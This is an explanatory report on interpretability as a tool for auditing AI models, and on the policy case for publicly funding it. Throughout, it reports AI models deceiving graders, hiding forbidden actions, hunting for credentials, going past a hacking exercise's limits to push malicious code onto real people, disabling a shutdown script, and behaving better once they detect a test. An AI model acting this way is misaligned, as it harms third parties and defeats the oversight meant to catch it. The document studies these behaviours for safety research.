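Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features to search for misbehaviour during training. It flagged a transcript for review if a feature for deception, unsafe behaviour or a similar concept was more active than in about 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model was, for example, only reading about the concept. People then read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its computer for the rules for grading its work. This process finds cases for people to examine but does not measure how often they occur.

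Sometimes what the model wrote was enough to reveal the problem. An early version was instructed not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer they contained. The model submitted that answer with a wider margin of error to look less suspicious, and it described this plan in its written reasoning. Features for manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were also active.

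Examining the model's internals was more informative when the model was told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate a task. It used one anyway and added a line that said "No_macro_used=True", which had no effect on the program. The model's text never mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions of its internals portrayed the line as a trick to mislead one. Anthropic did not test whether these hidden thoughts about grading caused the behaviour.

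In an experiment described in the Mythos Preview system card, an early version of the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and began searching the computer's memory for them. The researchers then tried weakening and strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", and both changes made the search less common. The model tried ordinary methods when the feature was weakened, because the idea of searching no longer came up, and often refused the task as unsafe when the feature was strengthened. These results contradict Astral Codex Ten's account, in which suppressing features for unsafe code made the model more aggressive.

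In some other situations, moderately strengthening the "unsafe code" feature made the bad action more common, but strengthening it further made the action rarer. Anthropic suggests that the feature both raises the action as an option and marks it as wrong, and that the model refuses when the signal is strong enough. An auditor therefore cannot assume that weakening the feature always makes behaviour safer.

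The effects of strengthening emotion directions were even harder to predict. Strengthening "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. These experiments used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final version takes destructive actions less often.

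### Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, reports significant awareness of being evaluated, which the model does not always put into words. Interpretability analyses also indicated that, while taking some reckless actions, the model was aware that they were wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the Institute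 disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

A model may write that it is in a test without believing it. Anthropic examined an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This experiment tested the model's stated excuse without any need to read its activations.

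### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no deception may have missed it. In May 2025 Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, argued that this problem prevents interpretability from providing highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed it could. It is natural to look for reassurance in a model's internal computation, because a deceptive model can easily produce the right answers, but faking the computation behind them seems much harder.

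Nanda objected that methods for reading a model's internals have problems as serious as those of behavioural tests. Superposition and imperfect tools leave gaps in any explanation, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He doubted that either approach could meet it for a superintelligent system without a breakthrough, though he was cautious about predicting what AI researchers might achieve.

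One of the best replies is that researchers would not have to find the deception, or prove it absent, if they could leave it out. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, and a circuit hidden in the other 0.1% would have no effect. Critics replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models they cover. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features, so researchers might not really understand the part they run. He was more open to the idea under a stricter definition of understanding, but doubted that anyone could meet that definition.

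Other researchers defended examining a model's internals by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. Companies train their chatbots heavily to sound friendly, so asking a commercial model about its goals may work less well than asking an experimental one. The commercial model's activations may have been under less pressure to look harmless than its answers. Future models might also reason in activations instead of words, in which case monitoring their written reasoning would reveal little. Training can make even readable reasoning less trustworthy. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, one of the problems covered in Anthropic's August 2026 report was that the company had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure.

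Nanda recommended that auditors combine examining a model's internals with behavioural methods, such as editing the model's reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or questioning many copies separately and comparing their answers. The combination helps only if the two approaches miss different flaws. The sandbagging game gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the red team's distracting habits caused errors both in people's reading of the transcripts and in the probes' results.

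### The release decision and its reviewers

Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its abilities, not because of anything found in its activations. The blogger thezvi explains in *Claude Mythos* that anyone with access could have used it to find unknown security holes in nearly all the world's software. Anthropic decided separately on internal use. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it made the model available in tools that let it act on a computer.

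Anthropic also publishes broader assessments of the risk from its models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". A 186-page report raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The system card for Mythos Preview describes one test for these. A model could evade detection by misbehaving so rarely that no audit would catch it. Anthropic therefore told the model to use a certain variable name in 1% of coding tasks, which should have produced about 40 cases in 4,000 attempts. The model used the name only 2 times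 when the prompt contained a random number, 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make one, and never otherwise.

Interpretability supports a different claim, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report gives four arguments for this claim. Three concern experience with earlier models, deliberately hostile training experiments and the training of the current models. The fourth rests on the alignment assessment, which in Anthropic's system cards combines behavioural tests with studies of internals, so interpretability contributes to only one argument for one of the eight claims. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which would weaken the assessment's behavioural tests.

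In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

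Interpretability was not the main reason for METR's agreement. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

More access would help, but reviewers also lack an accepted way to judge the evidence. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or taught it to game the benchmark.

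Limited capabilities may soon stop being a good reason for reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to non-public data, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

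## The case for interpretability as a national research priority

Anthropic's own researchers developed many of the tools it uses to audit its models, and outside reviewers have no agreed way to judge what those tools find. Some company leaders, researchers and officials want governments to treat interpretability as a national research priority. Their argument has five premises:

1. Organisations are starting to use AI systems that nobody understands in situations where mistakes can cost lives.
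2. Understanding of these systems lags behind their abilities.
3. Companies spend too little on interpretability, because others would share the benefit or because it takes too long to pay off.
4. Public money would speed up the research.
5. The results would make the systems safer to use.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes much of this case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, use training to correct any they found, and scan it again. Anthropic's target was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

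Amodei asks governments for rules rather than research grants. He wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but he opposes making such tests compulsory for now because it is not clear what a law should require. He also wants limits on chip exports to China, so that democracies have time to improve interpretability before they build the most powerful systems.

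The fullest plan for public spending is *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. It recommends that Congress fund research through grants, prizes, tax credits and commitments to buy successful products, but does not propose a budget. Federal agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for weaknesses in systems used for national security and try to fix them. Agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would favour systems that are easier to interpret.

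### Opaque systems in high-stakes use

Armed forces are already adopting AI. *AI Forge*, a 2026 research agenda from DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes a need for systems that can work in life-or-death situations and act faster than people can supervise them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says opacity is an especially serious problem in such settings because systems must perform reliably amid deception and rapid change.

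The FAS memo lists three weaknesses of current systems. They may rely on outdated facts, such as an alliance that has since ended. They can reveal secrets memorised in training, and users can trick them into giving dangerous help. The memo argues that interpretability could help developers edit facts, remove secrets and block the tricks. These are real problems, but some have simpler remedies. A developer can give a model up-to-date documents to read or keep secrets out of its training data, and neither step requires knowledge of the model's internals.

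Advocates warn that organisations will deploy opaque systems in dangerous settings, but also that opacity will stop organisations from deploying them. Amodei notes that some lenders cannot use such models to assess mortgages because the law requires an explanation. Another memo from FAS cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and predicts that low trust will slow adoption. Both can happen in different industries, but they call for different measures of success. Research should lead to fewer system failures if the worry is dangerous deployment, and to more people using the systems if the worry is slow adoption.

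A product can be safe enough to use even when its workings are poorly understood. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because clinical trials have shown their effects. Trials are informative partly because a drug cannot recognise that it is being tested. But Claude Mythos Preview sometimes showed signs of recognising a test without saying so. Opacity is therefore a stronger objection to using advanced AI than to using most other poorly understood technologies.

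### How far understanding lags behind

Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the powerful systems would arrive three to nine years before researchers could reliably diagnose them.

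Amodei hopes that export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on improving interpretability. That lead would not close the gap he describes unless the research also went faster than he expected. Anthropic's target date of 2027 depends on faster research, though Amodei presents the date as a goal and not a forecast.

These dates are estimates by one person at a company that sells AI. The FAS memo attributes the figure of 5 to 10 years to "AI companies" but cites only Amodei's essay for it.

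Amodei supports the premise with a count of features. Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3%. The true share may be lower, because most of the features in Sonnet's largest dictionary were dead. But there may be no fixed total to compare with, because of feature splitting.

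Later results support the premise better than this count does. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, AI agents without access to the training data found a planted objective in at most 15% of attempts, even with a natural language autoencoder. The experiments covered one artificial flaw in one model, but that rate is far from reliable detection of most problems. Even with better results, nobody could confirm that Anthropic had met its target, because calculating the share of "most model problems" detected would require a list of all the problems a model has.

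The gap could also narrow if companies used their most advanced systems for interpretability research, as the FAS memo suggests they could. If AI agents can do much of this work, estimates based on the pace of human researchers will be too pessimistic, although people would still need a way to check the agents' explanations.

### Whether companies underinvest

According to a standard argument in economics, companies might spend too little on research that benefits everyone. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and save each of ten AI companies $3 million. Together they would save $30 million, but a company that paid for the project alone would lose $7 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A government could fund the project and share the results.

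DARPA's main explanation is instead that the research has no immediate commercial payoff. A chatbot company earns little from proving that its model will work on a battlefield. Matthew Marge, who manages the AI Forge programme, wrote in slides for an August talk that "the market will not solve this organically" (*Frontier AI for National Security*, 2026). He is also arguing for his own programme's budget.

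However, private investors and companies already fund interpretability research. Goodfire, which worked on decomposing a language model's weights, raised $150 million in February 2026. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers value an explanation of each decision. He advises competitors who dislike this to invest more themselves. Google DeepMind's research on probes led fairly quickly to detectors that Google now uses in Gemini.

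None of this settles whether total spending on interpretability is too low. DARPA calls its chosen problems underfunded but doesn't estimate what companies spend on them or how much would be enough. Goodfire's investors expect a return, so the company has more reason to work on what customers will buy than to spend heavily on checking other companies' claims, publishing methods that failed or helping regulators agree on what counts as a good explanation. The claim of underfunding is therefore much more convincing for this kind of work than for interpretability as a whole.

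### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accepted much of this argument. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that experts often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It orders a DARPA-led programme on three subjects: interpretability, control (making systems reliably do what people intend) and robustness against attack. It also makes all three priorities in the government's next research strategy, as the FAS memo had recommended for interpretability, and proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems. It does not specify a budget for any of these measures.

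DARPA launched the programme, AI Forge, in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Its agenda came out of a workshop in January, where eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on 15 research challenges. Five of them come under interpretability:

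| Challenge | What researchers should achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Scaling causal interpretability | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress |
| Analysing long-horizon failures | Trace a failure to its origin many steps earlier, without access to the model's internals |
| Automating interpretability | Generate explanations suited to each user, for text, images and sound, and keep checking that they are true |
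| Interpreting AI agents | Explain why an agent took a sequence of actions, including its plans, tools and memory |
| Evaluating AI scientists | Judge research by systems that know more than the people checking it |

This is a broader idea of interpretability than most researchers in the field would use. The challenge on long-horizon failures excludes examining the model's internals, and the one on AI scientists is mostly about evaluating their work. The first challenge is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. In it, DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, while national security needs testable causal claims.

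DARPA writes in its agenda that "interpretability methods do not currently scale", because experts have to produce each explanation by hand. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of work on each circuit they interpreted in sparse models, even though those models were tiny. DARPA also warns that automating the work could produce fluent but unfaithful explanations that lead people to trust a system too much.

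The programme changed quickly. The agenda for its second cycle, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has only two interpretability challenges, which are to predict emerging failures early enough to act and to establish what caused them and how to correct them. The evaluation of AI scientists has moved to a new research area called AI Assurance, which also covers whether a system still deserves trust for a particular mission as conditions change. This separation is sensible because research on explaining failures and research on justifying trust can now have different tests of success.

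### Who gets access, and to what

University researchers often cannot afford to run the largest models, and companies may not want to share them. DARPA's AI Forge programme tries to get the two to work together. Companies provide credits for using their models, and the programme supplies computing power and realistic data. According to the programme's page, *AI Forge*, the companies get help from university researchers in return, along with credibility with national security agencies and a chance to shape how governments verify AI. The companies also helped to choose the research problems. This makes the problems more realistic, but it gives companies some influence over the standards officials will later use to judge them.

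An ordinary user's access is enough to study an agent's behaviour from outside, but a researcher who wants to find a circuit needs the model's weights and activations. The public documents include a promise of model credits but no commitment from companies to provide these internals. In the first cycle, researchers used cloud services and could not host the models themselves. If the credits cover only ordinary use, work on mechanisms will have to rely on models with public weights, and its findings may not carry over to other models. For example, the swap experiments on Claude worked only partly when Nanda's team repeated them on Qwen.

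Amodei points out that much interpretability research doesn't need huge computing resources, which makes it suitable for universities. Results on small networks, such as the algorithm for modular addition, support him. But a government that wants to know whether a particular commercial model is safe needs someone to examine that model.

The programme also restricts who can take part. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. A foreign researcher on a work visa can be a technical lead if approved. Each university can submit one proposal per cycle. These rules may suit military research, but they exclude many of the people who could speed up the work.

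In keeping with the underinvestment argument, projects should release their results under a permissive open-source licence so that companies and researchers outside the programme can use them too.

### How much money there is

None of AI Forge's main public documents gives a total budget. In its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle then limited each 12-month project to $1.5 million. This covers salaries, travel and overheads, while the programme pays for computing separately.

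Ten DARPA awards a year at that limit would cost $15 million, divided among three or four research areas. Goodfire's investment round alone would pay for 100 such awards. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that US agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to accelerate scientific research. That money covers 278 projects, at an average of about $18 million each. The comparison is rough because AI Forge's figures leave out computing, but it suggests that the government is spending far more on using AI than on understanding it.

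DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so there is no evidence yet from AI Forge on whether public money speeds up the research.

Congress has considered several related bills:

- In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The record of the House Science Committee shows that members added explainability and interpretability research by voice vote. A proposal to raise CAISI's authorised funding to $100 million was withdrawn by its sponsor.
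- In September a Texas congressman, August Pfluger, proposed that the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions to make AI more transparent and harder to attack, as described in San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026).
- In October senators from both parties introduced a bill on commercial AI that the Pentagon already uses. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

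The Senate bill is closer to Amodei's request for disclosure than to a research programme. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again. Even if a law authorises spending, Congress must still appropriate the money separately.

Some general research funding could also help. According to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a spending bill that passed the House included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and data. The resource supports all kinds of AI research, so interpretability would have to compete for a share.

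### Earlier and foreign programmes

DARPA funded research on explaining AI decisions from 2017 to 2021 through its explainable AI programme, whose teams tested explanations on people as well as on models. In a 2021 review, the programme's managers and advisers reported that users preferred a decision with an explanation to a decision alone. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of understanding an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations tended to be more useful when the AI was wrong.

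That last finding is encouraging for anyone who wants people to catch mistakes, but the finding about preferences means that satisfied users are poor evidence that an explanation works. The programme gives mixed support to the premise about public money. It produced many methods and a better understanding of how to test them. Yet four years after it ended, the Action Plan still described the inner workings of the best systems as poorly understood, though those systems had become much larger by then.

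Other governments support similar work, mostly within broader programmes. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which includes interpretability, in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners. Another British agency, ARIA, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme led by David Dalrymple that pursues the mathematical guarantees he and his colleagues proposed. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. China's National Natural Science Foundation has a major research plan on explainable and more general AI methods, and the EU funds explainable AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. These amounts cannot be used to rank governments' support for interpretability, because they pay for different mixtures of work over different periods.

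### Faster and wider use of AI

Research that explains how a model works can also help people build a better one. The FAS memo presents this as an advantage, because understanding models could lead to better designs and more precise editing of their stored knowledge. DARPA hopes the tools for auditing models could also extract new scientific concepts from them. In the launch statement for AI Forge, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), an NSF official predicted that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". If the aim is to let understanding catch up with capabilities, speeding up capabilities partly defeats it.

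The size of this effect is hard to estimate. A method for finding deception probably helps safety more than it helps a developer build a stronger model, while a method for removing useless parts of a network might help the developer more. Companies also have many other ways to improve their models, so interpretability may make little difference to how fast they do so.

Wider use of AI may be a bigger problem. DARPA describes the programme as a test of whether such research can make industry and government adopt AI sooner. Suppose better tools halve a system's failure rate, and officials respond by using it three times as often in dangerous settings. Failures would then rise by half. This could still be worthwhile if the system replaced something more dangerous, but the research would not have reduced the number of accidents caused by AI.

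### Explanations that officials take for assurance

An official who reads a clear account of why a model recommended a target may trust the recommendation more, even if the account is wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers was. DARPA recognises this danger and wants its automated explanations to be checked continuously. The checks would also need a measured error rate, because otherwise officials would be trusting a second system without knowing how often it fails.

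The danger is more concrete in the FAS proposal on procurement, under which an agency would count a system's opacity as part of its cost. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million accident, for an expected accident cost of $5 million. A more interpretable system costs $12 million but has a 0.5% chance of the same accident, or $2.5 million in expected cost. The agency should buy the interpretable system, because its total is $14.5 million instead of $15 million. But if interpretability reduces the chance only to 0.7%, the interpretable system's total is $15.5 million and the opaque one is the better choice.

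The decision depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points that nobody can currently measure. By the memo's own account, agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, which is difficult. A premature ranking could reward suppliers for explanations that look convincing. Suppliers might then reasonably train their models to produce more readable explanations, whether or not these matched what the models computed.

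A fairer version of the policy would reward explanations that help independent testers predict how a system will behave on new cases, the test Barez and colleagues recommend for research.

### What the policy texts promise

The main policy texts use words such as "verifiable", "auditable" and "reliable" without always specifying the evidence behind them. Their aims correspond to very different strengths of assurance:

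| Aim | Closest kind of assurance | What it would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandboxes that are provably secure | Proof | An exact list of forbidden actions |
| A way to block every attempt to trick a model into giving dangerous help | Proof | An exact definition of dangerous help |
| Estimates of rare but catastrophic failures | Statistical bound | Realistic samples, or a reliable method of estimating beyond them |
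| A scan that finds most of a model's problems | Detector with measured error rates | A representative set of real problems |
| Justified confidence in high-stakes use | Expert judgement | An agreed standard for the evidence |

Amodei says only that blocking every jailbreak might become possible if people could look inside models. He also proposes a scan with a more modest aim, a "high probability" of finding problems, which allows for some misses. But training a model against the scan could teach the model to evade it, as can happen with lie detectors.

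The FAS memo and DARPA's agenda both use the phrase "justified confidence", but neither defines how much evidence would justify confidence. A single successful investigation and a carefully measured detector might both count as enough.

DARPA's agenda comes closest to seeking guarantees in its work on control, not interpretability. A sandbox restricts what an agent can do, such as which files it can read. Engineers may be able to prove that these restrictions hold whatever the model inside computes, as with the filter for card numbers. Even here, DARPA allows for trade-offs with performance and ultimately refers to the strongest possible evidence rather than a guarantee. None of its five interpretability challenges calls for proof that a model will never do something.

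Control also covers the estimates of catastrophic failures. DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use, even if the agent can recognise ordinary tests. Interpretability, monitoring and containment would each supply part of the evidence for a broader assurance case. Anthropic's risk report gives interpretability a similarly limited role.

After 12 months, each AI Forge team has to demonstrate its results to the programme's governing council. A demonstration can establish that a method found a flaw in one model. To learn how often the method misses flaws, the council would have to test it on models the team had not seen, including some with no flaw.

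## Choosing between complete explanation and practical tools

A government or charity funding interpretability has to choose between practical tools that help with today's models, even though nobody fully understands those models, and research that aims at a complete explanation and may take many years. Of the two, only a complete explanation could support a claim that a network will never do something, but practical tools may prevent more harm in the next few years. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards practical tools.

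### Google DeepMind tries simple methods first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it now starts from a safety problem, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers. The researchers then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models and which should show whether they are making progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. Researchers may also explore without a task in mind, but they should stop after a set period, often a couple of weeks, and decide whether to continue.

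The team followed this rule when it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model had been told that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to interfere. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

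Another of their examples did require access to the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it detected that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better here than this simple subtraction.

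Nanda, Engels and colleagues regret how they studied autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any given use. They learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests, where plain probes outperformed autoencoders. They still consider autoencoders good for finding things nobody was looking for.

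A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such cases but fail against a model that plans its lies more carefully.

The team does not rule out complete explanation and says it would welcome any complicated method that verifiably works on an important task. But *Interview: Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, a post on the forum Tildes, quotes Nanda saying he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees some people want.

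### Anthropic turns to monitoring and investigations

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. For years its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to study how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

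Anthropic wants better monitors that read activations, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text will probably miss more as this continues.

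The other main reason is that models have already misbehaved, attacking real people's systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced it. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

This also affects DeepMind's rule. The investigation of Gemini succeeded because the model's written reasoning pointed to the right explanation. If future models write down less of their reasoning, the simplest methods will fail more often and researchers will need to examine activations sooner. That strengthens the case for practical tools that read internals without requiring a complete explanation of the model. These tools are not yet dependable. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese report on the update, says that Anthropic does not consider such monitoring reliable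 enough to be the main line of defence, though it can catch problems that other monitors miss.

The two companies disagree somewhat about method. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. His team picks an interesting behaviour and tries many experiments until it understands that behaviour. DeepMind's researchers regard his team as unusually successful, but they doubt that most others could work so freely without wasting months.

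### Are neural networks already readable?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata challenges the belief that complete explanation is out of reach. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons do one understandable job. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, but he helped produce some of that early evidence at OpenAI and had long been pessimistic.

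The best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers thought the network had packed unrelated things together to save space. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

Cammarata also trained new versions of the network. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused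 superposition, the neurons in the smallest networks should have combined unrelated things.

For language models he offers a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. It counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately and called each a "pole":

| Share of neuron poles | What the audit found |
| --- | --- |
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
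| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied. He credits better tools and newer models for the improvement since then. He also thinks many neurons with seemingly unrelated functions developed one function from another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

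If he is right, researchers could list a network's features by going through its neurons one by one instead of relying on an autoencoder, which would remove one obstacle to a guarantee.

But the audit is still far from such a list. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles nobody understands. The percentages also depend on where the auditors set the threshold for weak activations and on what they count as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the figures as precise. A neuron's weaker activations tend to be less tidy than its strong ones, and a rare failure could depend on the weaker ones.

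### Support and doubts

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of the features in transcoders, which researchers train to replace hard-to-read neurons, closely match single neurons. The matching neuron's activation predicted very well whether the feature would be active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. For these features, the transcoder had mostly rediscovered neurons that the original network already contained.

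In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. She also notes that Goodfire's weight decomposition found fewer active pieces than neurons in the MLPs. If she is right, the neurons would be readable, but the information that passes between layers would still be tangled.

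In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons have also been useful in practice. Without extra training, individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adjusting neurons changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped auditors find planted behaviours.

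Shone and Dunlap then examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An ordinary test would have shown only that the models gave fewer right answers.

Sceptics doubt that readable neurons bring a complete explanation much closer. In the article that Newsroom America summarises, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it does not make the underlying problems easier. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

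Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be reasonable because they concern different kinds of understanding. Knowing what activates a neuron is a small part of knowing what the network will do. ARC's researchers could describe several of the 16 neurons in their 432-weight network but could not deduce the network's accuracy. In a large model, many thousands of neurons act together on each token, and Cammarata accepts that nobody knows how much their combinations matter.

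A measurement by a LessWrong user suggests that this difficulty grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and setting the rest to zero. The loss could rise by at most 2.9%, a figure taken from a follow-up paper by Cammarata's colleagues. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed only 21.5%, but that was still about twenty times as many neurons because the largest model is so much bigger. Setting activations to zero is a crude way to remove neurons and may inflate these counts. Even so, a person trying to explain one prediction would have to examine more neurons in the larger model, however clear each one was.

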